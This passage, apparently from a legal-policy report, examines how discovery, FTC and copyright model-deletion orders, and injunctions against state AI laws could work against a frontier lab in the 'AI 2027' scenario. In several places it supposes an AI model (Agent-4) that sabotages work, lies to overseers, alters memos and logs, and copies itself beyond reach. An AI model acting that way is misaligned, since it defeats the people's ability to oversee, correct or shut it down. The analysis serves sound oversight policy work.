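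Gonzalez Rogers kept most evidence about the dangers of AI out of the trial, so safety decisions came up largely as evidence about Altman's honesty. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct, but Piedmont Exedra reports that he was assuming Molo could prove it. Sutskever had admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

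Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner told the court about Altman's "resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified about OpenAI's disbanded safety teams but conceded, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, that the company's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. The jury did not have to decide who was right because it found that Musk had sued too late.

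### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copying their articles, and the *Times* has asked the court to order models destroyed. In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT conversations that might contain their text. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

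In *Order*, Wang (2025) changed course on 13 May, 111 days after that hearing, because OpenAI still had not said whether it would save those chats voluntarily. She ordered the company to preserve and store separately all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order immediately changed OpenAI's daily operations, because its data systems had to keep conversations that users worldwide believed they had erased. OpenAI (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June, Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, refused to narrow the order. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User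 Data* (2025).

OpenAI had to save newly deleted data for 136 days. This duty ended on 26 September under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had identified.

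Wang's two-page order is a useful precedent for anyone suing a frontier lab. She didn't apply the *Winter* test or require a bond, because she was protecting evidence rather than deciding whether OpenAI should stop a harmful activity. A judge could use the same power to make OpenBrain keep old versions of Agent-4 and records of what Agent-4's copies did.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read some of the saved conversations. OpenAI had tens of billions, and the two sides agreed on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security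 Insider (2026) explains that Wang thought the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect users' privacy.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also gave the publishers access to parts of Brockman's journal, which they knew about from Musk's case. In May, three days after Musk lost, she ordered OpenAI to hand over depositions of Altman, Brockman and others from his case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported. Evidence from a failed lawsuit can therefore save a later plaintiff months of work.

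News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, describe how long the rest took. The *Times* sued on 27 December 2023 and sent its first requests 58 days later. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no efficient way to search its training data. Wang therefore had the publishers' lawyers search it, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers say OpenAI had been able to search the data efficiently all along, and that they learned this only in April 2026, when they deposed its representative, Vincent Monaco, a second time. Wang had ordered the second deposition because Monaco was not properly prepared for the first.

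That was 775 days after the first request. By July 2026 the publishers had counted at least 14 motions and 11 hearings, and they asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete data after Wang's preservation order. These are one side's accusations, and much of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

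If the accusations are true, a lab misled a federal court for about two years about what its systems could do. Whether or not they are true, the judge had no quick way to check them. A plaintiff asking about Agent-4's behaviour would have the same problem, because only OpenBrain would know which of its records anyone could search.

### Whether people write less down

The prospect of discovery might deter executives from deceiving their boards or the public, but evidence for that is hard to find because an executive who decides against a deception leaves little trace of that decision. The prospect of discovery evidently did not deter Brockman from keeping a candid journal.

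There is better evidence that some people in the industry avoid leaving records. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of destroying evidence in an antitrust case that Musk's companies had brought against OpenAI and Apple. A former chief financial officer of xAI, who worked there from April to July 2025, swore that people there communicated by disappearing messages by default. He said he discussed business with Musk only through the apps Signal and XChat, and that Musk set the messages to disappear within a week. He also said executives used shorter settings for more sensitive information, and that he understood Musk wanted to make sure nobody preserved the messages.

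He now works for OpenAI, which gives xAI a reason to question his account. xAI denied OpenAI's claim about disappearing messages, saying it was not aware of any relevant ones. OpenAI called that answer evasive because such messages no longer exist. But in the dispute over Musk's purchase of Twitter, a Delaware judge concluded in 2022 that his side had probably let relevant Signal messages auto-delete. Musk was publicly recommending Signal by January 2021, before his lawsuits against OpenAI, so the habit cannot have begun with those cases.

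Sutskever sent his 2023 memo as a disappearing email because, he said, he feared a leak. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". But copies survived and reached Musk's lawyers. Sutskever's fear of leaks shows that the risk of whistleblowing, like the risk of litigation, can discourage people from keeping records.

In *AI 2027*, if OpenBrain's researchers had discussed Agent-4's sabotage only in messages that were deleted after a week, most of September's discussion would have vanished before the leak in October. Companies must by law preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a plaintiff can trigger that duty before filing by sending a warning letter. If a company destroys electronic evidence on purpose, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. That helps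 the plaintiff at trial, but the trial would come long after December.

A lab would find it harder to stop keeping technical records than to stop recording conversations, because its engineers need logs and saved models to find out why something went wrong. Technical records may also be better evidence of what a model did, if the model has not altered them. A plaintiff worried about Agent-4 should probably ask for these records first.

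### Whistleblowers and congressional subpoenas

An employee can send a document to a reporter or an attorney general within minutes. Journalists reported the Anthropic merger proposal within days of the meeting in November 2023, while Sutskever's sworn account took almost two years to become public. The *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed article about Altman's dismissal in March 2025, six months before Sutskever's deposition. He confirmed some of the article under oath and corrected other parts.

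Congress can also demand information without filing a lawsuit. A committee can issue a subpoena in a day, set a deadline of a week or two and publish what it receives. But a company that refuses can delay for much longer. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website. He did not comply fully, so the Senate sued him. A judge ordered him to comply in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena. If OpenBrain resisted the October subpoenas in *AI 2027* for as long, Congress would get a court order in August 2028.

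A whistleblower can also speed up discovery by telling a plaintiff exactly what to ask for. During Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyers pressed him about a second memo, on Brockman, which they did not have. Thirty days after the deposition, MLex (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had upheld an order requiring him to produce it. The memo was a single document that everybody agreed existed, whereas the publishers' broad requests about OpenAI's training data led to two years of argument.

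OpenBrain's September memo would be just as easy to identify after the leak. If a plaintiff sued at once and needed the same 30 days, the order would come between 31 October and 30 November. Agent-5 might already be running by then, but humans wrote the memo before Agent-5 existed, so it could not have misled them. The plaintiff would still need to check the original memo against the whistleblower's copy, in case Agent-4 had altered the original.

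## Orders to delete a trained model

A model deletion order makes a company destroy a trained model because of how the company made it. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models in its copyright case, and it would need such an order to get it. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, since disgorgement normally means giving up the profits of wrongdoing. Most of the orders a lab might face concern money, documents or corporate structure, but this one would take away the model.

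### Why delete the model as well as the data

A company that has already trained a model on unlawfully collected data loses little by deleting the data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to let companies keep algorithms built from such data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who argued in 2021 that such companies "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it.

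Weil compares the remedy to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, which stops prosecutors from using evidence the police found through an illegal search. A judge applying that doctrine does not ask whether the evidence is accurate, and a judge can likewise order a model deleted without asking whether the model is dangerous.

### Four FTC cases

| Company | Violation | What it had to delete | Deadline | First conduct to order | How the case ended |
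|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Falsely telling Facebook users it would not collect identifying data | The data and any algorithms derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | 2014 to November 2019 (5 years) | Default |
| Everalbum | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Photos from closed accounts, some face data, and models trained on users' images | 30 days for photos, 90 for models | 2017 to May 2021 (4 years) | Settlement |
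| WW/Kurbo | Collecting children's data without parental consent | The data and any models built with it | 90 days for models | 2014 to March 2022 (8 years) | Settlement |
| Rite Aid | Unfair use of facial recognition in shops | Images and any algorithms built with them | 45 days for photos and videos | 2012 to December 2023 (11 years) | Settlement |

In the summer of 2014, Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled voters, paid people to take surveys through a Facebook app, with a promise that the app would not download their names or other identifying information. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the app collected their Facebook IDs anyway, along with data about 50 to 65 million of their friends. Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher who ran the app, trained an algorithm on the results to predict people's personalities from the pages they liked.

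The FTC filed its complaint in July 2019, when the company had been bankrupt for over a year. Nobody answered, so the commissioners accepted the allegations as fact and issued an order 124 days after the complaint. The *Final Order* covers "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data. It took effect 60 days after the FTC served it, and the company then had 10 days to delete everything. Even uncontested, the case took at least 194 days from complaint to deletion deadline. That is more than twice as long as the crisis after the leak in *AI 2027*.

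Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people installed. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company used millions of faces from its users' photos to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. The FTC's *Complaint* charges Everalbum with misleading users about whether face recognition was switched on and with keeping photos after promising to delete them, but neither count is about the training itself.

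The settlement went much further than those charges. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had to delete every model "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. That included the technology behind Paravision, even though Everalbum had built that version only with photos of users who had agreed to face recognition in the app. Everalbum thus lost the models behind its other business because of misleading statements about a photo app. A plaintiff might hope for a similar result against a lab that misled its users about what happened to their chats.

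Phillips notes that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, agreed in July 2019 to destroy the algorithms derived from the Facebook data. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) mistakenly thought the later Everalbum settlement was the first in which the FTC had required this kind of deletion.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed its weight-loss app Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users signed up as over 13 and later changed their birthdates to show they were younger, but the app let them stay. WW paid $1.5 million and had 90 days to destroy its models, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

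Rite Aid is the most useful of the four cases for someone worried about a dangerous model. The FTC (2023) said that the pharmacy chain had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, and the stipulated order it filed that year describes the charge as unfair practices in using the technology. HIPAA Journal lists false matches among the problems. The FTC obtained a ban on the technology and the deletion of algorithms, and Rite Aid had to tell other companies to delete their copies. The FTC could therefore act because of what a system did to people, as well as how a company got its data. However, the case involved harm that had already happened to real customers.

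None of the four companies contested the deletion in court. Three agreed to it, and the fourth was bankrupt and did not respond. A frontier lab would have strong reason to contest an order to delete its best model, and the FTC could not rely on these cases to show that a court would uphold the order.

### A more cautious FTC

The FTC has recently been less willing to use the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete data, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that all options were still available, but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem".

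The FTC also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* presents this as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair. A forecast of AI takeover would probably not count as such evidence. The FTC still orders companies to delete data in ordinary privacy cases. In June 2026 it required an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed information about more than 10.1 million students, according to *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026).

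### Destruction under copyright law

Copyright owners can seek a destruction order themselves, without the FTC. Under the federal Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 503), a judge can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to reproduce them, such as printing plates. The *New York Times* relies on this section in asking for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models and any training sets that contain its work.

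The newspaper would have to persuade the judge that a model is a copy of its articles or a device for making copies. The newspaper has a reasonable argument if the model can repeat an article almost word for word. OpenAI can reply that a model consists of numbers derived from an enormous amount of text, very little of it written by the *Times*. Even if the *Times* wins that argument, the judge "may" order destruction under section 503 but doesn't have to, and can choose any other "reasonable disposition". A judge could require OpenAI to pay for a licence or stop the model from repeating articles.

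A court can order destruction only as part of a final judgment. It can impound infringing material earlier, but Rule 65's limits on emergency orders also apply to impoundment. The *Times* case was far from a final judgment in May 2026.

The authors who sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* reached a settlement that did not affect the company's models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that downloading the pirated copies was not fair use, but that scanning books Anthropic had bought and training models on them was fair use, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

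This split ruling probably explains why the settlement covers files and not models. The authors had a strong claim about how Anthropic obtained the books, but no ruling that any model was unlawful. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), by the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, reports that Anthropic also certified that it had not used material from the two collections in any commercial model. The certification does not cover research models that Anthropic never sold.

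Anthropic agreed to pay the authors and to destroy any pirated files it has no duty to preserve. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and that several appeals followed. The settlement does not cover what Anthropic's models produce, as National Law Review explains, so authors could still sue over a model that reproduced their books and ask for its destruction.

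### Copies and descendants

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The lab will have copies on the servers that run it for users, in backups and perhaps at several cloud companies. It will also have checkpoints, the versions it saved during training. An order that covered only the finished model would let the lab keep a checkpoint saved the day before training ended, which would be almost as capable.

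An order to delete a model may also cover models the lab made from it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so a fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights and would be hard to exclude from an order like Everalbum's. In distillation, a lab trains a new model to imitate an existing one's answers. The new model may never see the unlawful data, so the lab could argue that it did not use that data to develop the new model. The wording of the Cambridge Analytica order would help a plaintiff more here, because it covers anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. A judge might still hesitate to order the destruction of every later model in a family because of one bad source used years earlier.

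The lab would also keep its staff, code and chips, and a deletion order wouldn't necessarily stop it from training a replacement on lawful data. Under a 90-day deadline like Everalbum's, OpenBrain could complete four of its three-week training runs before it had to delete the old model.

Deletion achieves even less if a lab has published the model's weights, because the order would not bind the thousands of strangers who had downloaded them independently. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the Facebook data. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate certified to Facebook that they had deleted it, but other people or companies still had the data or models based on it in 2019, according to Phillips.

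### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC relies mainly on sworn statements to verify deletion. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury, keep records and produce them within 10 days of a request. FTC staff could also interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to talk. These measures work best when employees know what happened and are afraid to lie.

A judge could appoint an independent engineer to make a digital fingerprint of each known weight file, search the frontier lab's storage for matches, and examine logs that show who copied the files. But a small change to a file gives it a different fingerprint, and a search of the lab's own systems would not find a drive in somebody's house. The engineer could show that the lab had deleted the copies it admitted to having, but could not rule out others. If the model had been able to copy itself elsewhere or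 alter the logs, employees might unknowingly give false sworn statements about the deletion.

Deletion can also conflict with the duty to preserve evidence. Everalbum could keep material it needed for pending litigation if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Large AI companies face so many lawsuits that some plaintiff will usually need an old model as evidence. In a case about Agent-4, the plaintiffs themselves would want to keep the saved versions that might prove it had been lying. A sensible order would require the lab to switch the model off everywhere and give one encrypted copy to an independent custodian, with deletion to follow when the cases end.

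Instead of deleting a model, a lab might offer machine unlearning, altering the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, but that can cost as much as building a new one. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, but they may only hide what the model learned, and a little more training can sometimes bring it back. A judge would struggle to tell whether a model had lost the content of a newspaper article or had only been trained not to reproduce it. Unlearning would also do little to make a model less dangerous, since one that had unlearned every *Times* article could still be able to break into a computer.

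### Deletion as a threat

These orders would reach a dangerous model only by chance. A harmless app that used children's data without consent is at risk, while a lab that licensed all its training data could build something like Agent-4 without giving anyone grounds for deletion. Few labs are likely to have licensed everything, since they train on huge amounts of material from the internet. A plaintiff might therefore find a violation, but would then have to explain why a few unlicensed articles justified destroying a model worth billions of dollars.

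Supporters of the remedy can answer that the threat might be enough, and Clarifai's behaviour is some evidence for this. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the OkCupid settlement did not require it to delete anything. Yet on 7 April 2026, within about two weeks of the settlement, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that Clarifai also deleted the facial-recognition models it had trained on them. Some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak, so the FTC was not the only source of pressure.

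But OkCupid had supplied those photos 12 years earlier, and models trained on them were probably worth little by 2026. Anthropic, which had far more to lose in *Bartz*, paid $1.5 billion and gave up files that it said no commercial model depended on. The two cases suggest that companies will delete old models to avoid trouble, but would rather pay than lose valuable ones. A lab that believed it was a few months from superintelligence would be willing to pay even more.

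The threat of deletion could be more useful in negotiations. A lab facing a real chance of deletion might agree to outside testing or limits on internal use to keep its model. The FTC or a state attorney general could ask for terms like these, much as California and Delaware obtained safety promises from OpenAI when it wanted to restructure. Copyright owners would have the same leverage, but most would probably prefer money.

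## Injunctions that block AI laws

An AI company can ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop a state from enforcing a law the company considers unconstitutional, even before the state has accused anyone of breaking it. Lawyers call this a pre-enforcement challenge. In a takeover scenario, a successful challenge could deprive a state attorney general of the incident reports that might have revealed the danger.

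### How a company challenges a state law

States are generally immune from lawsuits in federal court, so the company sues the official who would enforce the law, usually the attorney general. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this method in *Ex parte Young* (1908), which is why so many technology cases name Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The company also needs standing, which it has under *Driehaus* if it intends to do something that the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement.

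The company then requests a preliminary injunction, preferably before the law takes effect, and the judge applies the *Winter* test. The two sides mostly argue about the wording of the law, so the judge can often rule without discovery. If the judge grants the injunction, the attorney general can't enforce the law against the company while the case continues.

Companies that challenge disclosure laws usually argue that the laws compel speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The result often depends on how closely the judge examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. Rational-basis review requires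 only a legitimate purpose and a sensible connection to it.

Another common ground is interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and judges have inferred that a state may not discriminate against that trade or burden it far more than the local benefits justify. AI companies can argue that they can't build a different model for each state. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The argument would be weaker still for a company like OpenBrain, whose staff work in California.

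A company can also argue federal preemption, meaning that a federal law overrides the state law. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a California law that made large platforms remove deceptive election content, because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI, so a lab would have trouble using this argument against California's SB 53.

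### Deepfakes and children's websites

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her campaign advertisements. On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law, effective immediately, against distributing deceptive AI-generated election material. Kohls sued the same day. On 2 October, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also covered satire. He left in place a labelling rule for audio recordings. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

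If California passed an emergency AI law on 15 October in the *AI 2027* scenario, a judge who worked as fast as Mendez could suspend it by 30 October. But Mendez's case was easy to understand, because he could watch Kohls's video and read the law, and political satire has strong constitutional protection.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* may matter more to frontier labs, because it concerned a duty to write about risk. A California law regulated the design of websites that children are likely to use. Before a company launched a new feature, it had to report in writing on how the feature might harm children, including through harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, sued in December 2022. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law 278 days later, more than nine months before it was due to take effect.

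In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the reporting requirement, because the law required companies to give opinions on what content might harm children. The court told Freeman to reconsider most of the rest. The Supreme Court had just ruled in another NetChoice case that judges must consider the full range of a law's applications before blocking all of it. Freeman blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California appealed.

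A lab could compare its catastrophic-risk assessments to those reports. California could answer that whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is a factual question, while deciding which content harms children involves contested values. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive either way, since they don't require the lab to publish anything.

### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

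California's AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI sued three days earlier. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional because it compelled speech, took trade secrets without compensation and was too vague.

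xAI requested a preliminary injunction on 16 January, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused it on 4 March, 47 days later. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but a possibility is not enough under *Winter*. He also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, which Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes. Elon Musk had lost his own request for an injunction against OpenAI for a similar reason.

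Bernal's ruling doesn't settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI appealed, telling the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). At the argument on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). By then, California had been free to enforce the law for almost 11 months.

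The appeal could affect laws that deal directly with catastrophic risk. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, while xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants rational-basis review. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. LASST, the group suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed a brief supporting California. Its lawyer Ben Rashkovich expects California to win, but told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave such laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". Even intermediate scrutiny would give labs a better basis for those requests than rational-basis review.

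### Colorado's law disappears without a ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. After a delay, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April. It argued that the law was too vague, regulated companies outside Colorado, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and would make xAI alter the answers of its chatbot Grok. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) notes that xAI has no offices in Colorado and that each violation could carry a penalty of up to $20,000.

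The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, 15 days after the complaint, relying only on equal protection. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department said the law pushed companies to discriminate to avoid unequal results and let them discriminate to increase diversity. Weiser then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had ruled on a preliminary injunction. xAI would not request one until Weiser had finished writing the detailed rules.

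The judge never had to decide, because Colorado's legislators repealed the law and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules that start in 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) describes these changes and attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges. The lawsuit was probably not the main cause, because Weiser and the governor had both expressed doubts about the law since 2024, and the governor's working group had published a proposed amendment on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. But the suit gave legislators another reason to finish before June, and xAI obtained protection from the law without having to prove its claims.

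An attorney general pressed for time might make the same agreement over a safety law. If Bonta agreed not to enforce SB 53 against OpenBrain until a judge had ruled, OpenBrain could avoid writing its reports throughout the crisis in *AI 2027*. Bonta has defended California's AI laws in court, so he would have less reason to agree than Weiser did.

### The executive order and the task force

The Colorado intervention followed President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The attorney general created the task force in a memo of 9 January, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which makes challenging such laws its "sole responsibility". The memo allows challenges based on interstate commerce, preemption or any other reason a state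 law might be illegal. Task force members consult White House advisers on which laws to challenge.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Justice Department's task force must persuade a judge in each case because Congress has not expressly barred states from regulating AI, as it did with fares and routes when it deregulated the airlines. Weiser told MS NOW that the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws unless Congress acts (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*).

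The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws by 11 March. The department had not done so by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

News reports up to November 2026 describe only two court actions by the Justice Department against state AI laws, and the department started neither case:

- In April it joined xAI's suit in Colorado. Its press release did not mention the task force.
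- In August it filed a statement supporting xAI in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that turn real people's photos into sexual images. The statement cited the executive order and warned states against measures that "hinder American national and economic security", as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* says that the executive order exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre permits and government procurement. But those exemptions apply only to the federal legislation that the order proposes, and do not stop the department from suing over such laws.

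In the Minnesota case, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect, and Judge Donovan Frank refused two days later. He wrote that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested "that harm is not immediate", according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, again citing the delay, and xAI appealed the same day. The Justice Department's support for xAI evidently did not outweigh the delay.

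Neither case is much of a guide to how the department would challenge a law on catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not regulate discrimination, so the Colorado argument would not apply. The department might instead argue that frontier AI is a national security matter that states should leave to the federal government. OpenBrain has a Pentagon contract and the president's support, so it could reasonably hope for that kind of help.

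Congress could settle the question by passing a preemption law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a later bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". States might still be able to enforce charity and public nuisance law under that wording. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to forbid preemption and to help prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence".

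### Who benefits when a judge blocks a law

Until recently, a federal judge who thought a law was unconstitutional would often bar the government from enforcing it against anyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the president's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue these universal injunctions. A judge can give each plaintiff complete relief, but may not extend the order just to protect other people. The Court's reasoning was about the powers of federal judges, so it should also apply to injunctions against state officials.

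If xAI won its injunction against AB 2013, California could still enforce the law against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already comply with it, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. In a crisis, an injunction for one lab would leave its competitors' reporting duties in place, but those duties would help little if the lab that sued had the dangerous model.

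Companies have several ways around *CASA*. A trade association can sue on behalf of its members, as NetChoice did, and a group of companies might bring a class action. A published Ninth Circuit decision would also bind federal trial judges in California and eight other western states, though not in New York or Illinois. A second lab suing in one of those western states could cite the first lab's victory and expect a quick injunction of its own.

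*CASA* may do less to limit an order against a lab. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The judge can help only by ordering the neighbour to turn the music down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. A training run is similar, because a judge can't halt it for one plaintiff and let it continue for everyone else. The defendant could still argue that a smaller order, such as a ban on using the model near the plaintiff's computers, would be enough.

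### Comparing a law with a lab

Suppose that in October of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain asks one judge to block SB 53's reporting rules while former employees ask another to halt Agent-4. OpenBrain would start with an advantage over the former employees on every part of the *Winter* test.

OpenBrain could rely on the First Amendment and the text of SB 53 to show that it is likely to succeed. Once it showed that the law restricts or compels speech, the state would generally have to justify the law. The former employees would still need to find a legal duty that OpenBrain had broken.

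The difference is greatest for irreparable harm. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court said that losing free-speech rights, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. If OpenBrain had a strong speech claim, it would need little further evidence of harm, whereas the former employees would have to show that a catastrophe was likely, however strong their legal claim. OpenBrain could also sue well before a law took effect, because legislatures publish the date in advance. The former employees might learn about Agent-4 only after it was running, and then have to explain to a judge like Frank why they had waited.

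On the balance of hardships, California would argue that it lost information it needed during an emergency. It could also quote Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in 2012 that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks one of its laws. But California could not put a dollar figure on the delay, whereas OpenBrain could do so for idle chips when it opposed the former employees' request.

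Judges usually decide the public interest the same way as the constitutional question, since they say that the public gains nothing from an unconstitutional law. If the law is probably valid, the state has the better argument on the public interest. Frank found that it favoured Minnesota "steeply", and CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he pointed to the law's overwhelming support from both parties. The former employees could not cite a legislative vote, and OpenBrain could answer them with declarations from the Pentagon.

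Judges have not always ruled as this comparison would suggest:

| State law | Challenger | Complaint | First ruling on a preliminary injunction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, children's websites | NetChoice | 14 December 2022 | Granted, 18 September 2023 | 278 |
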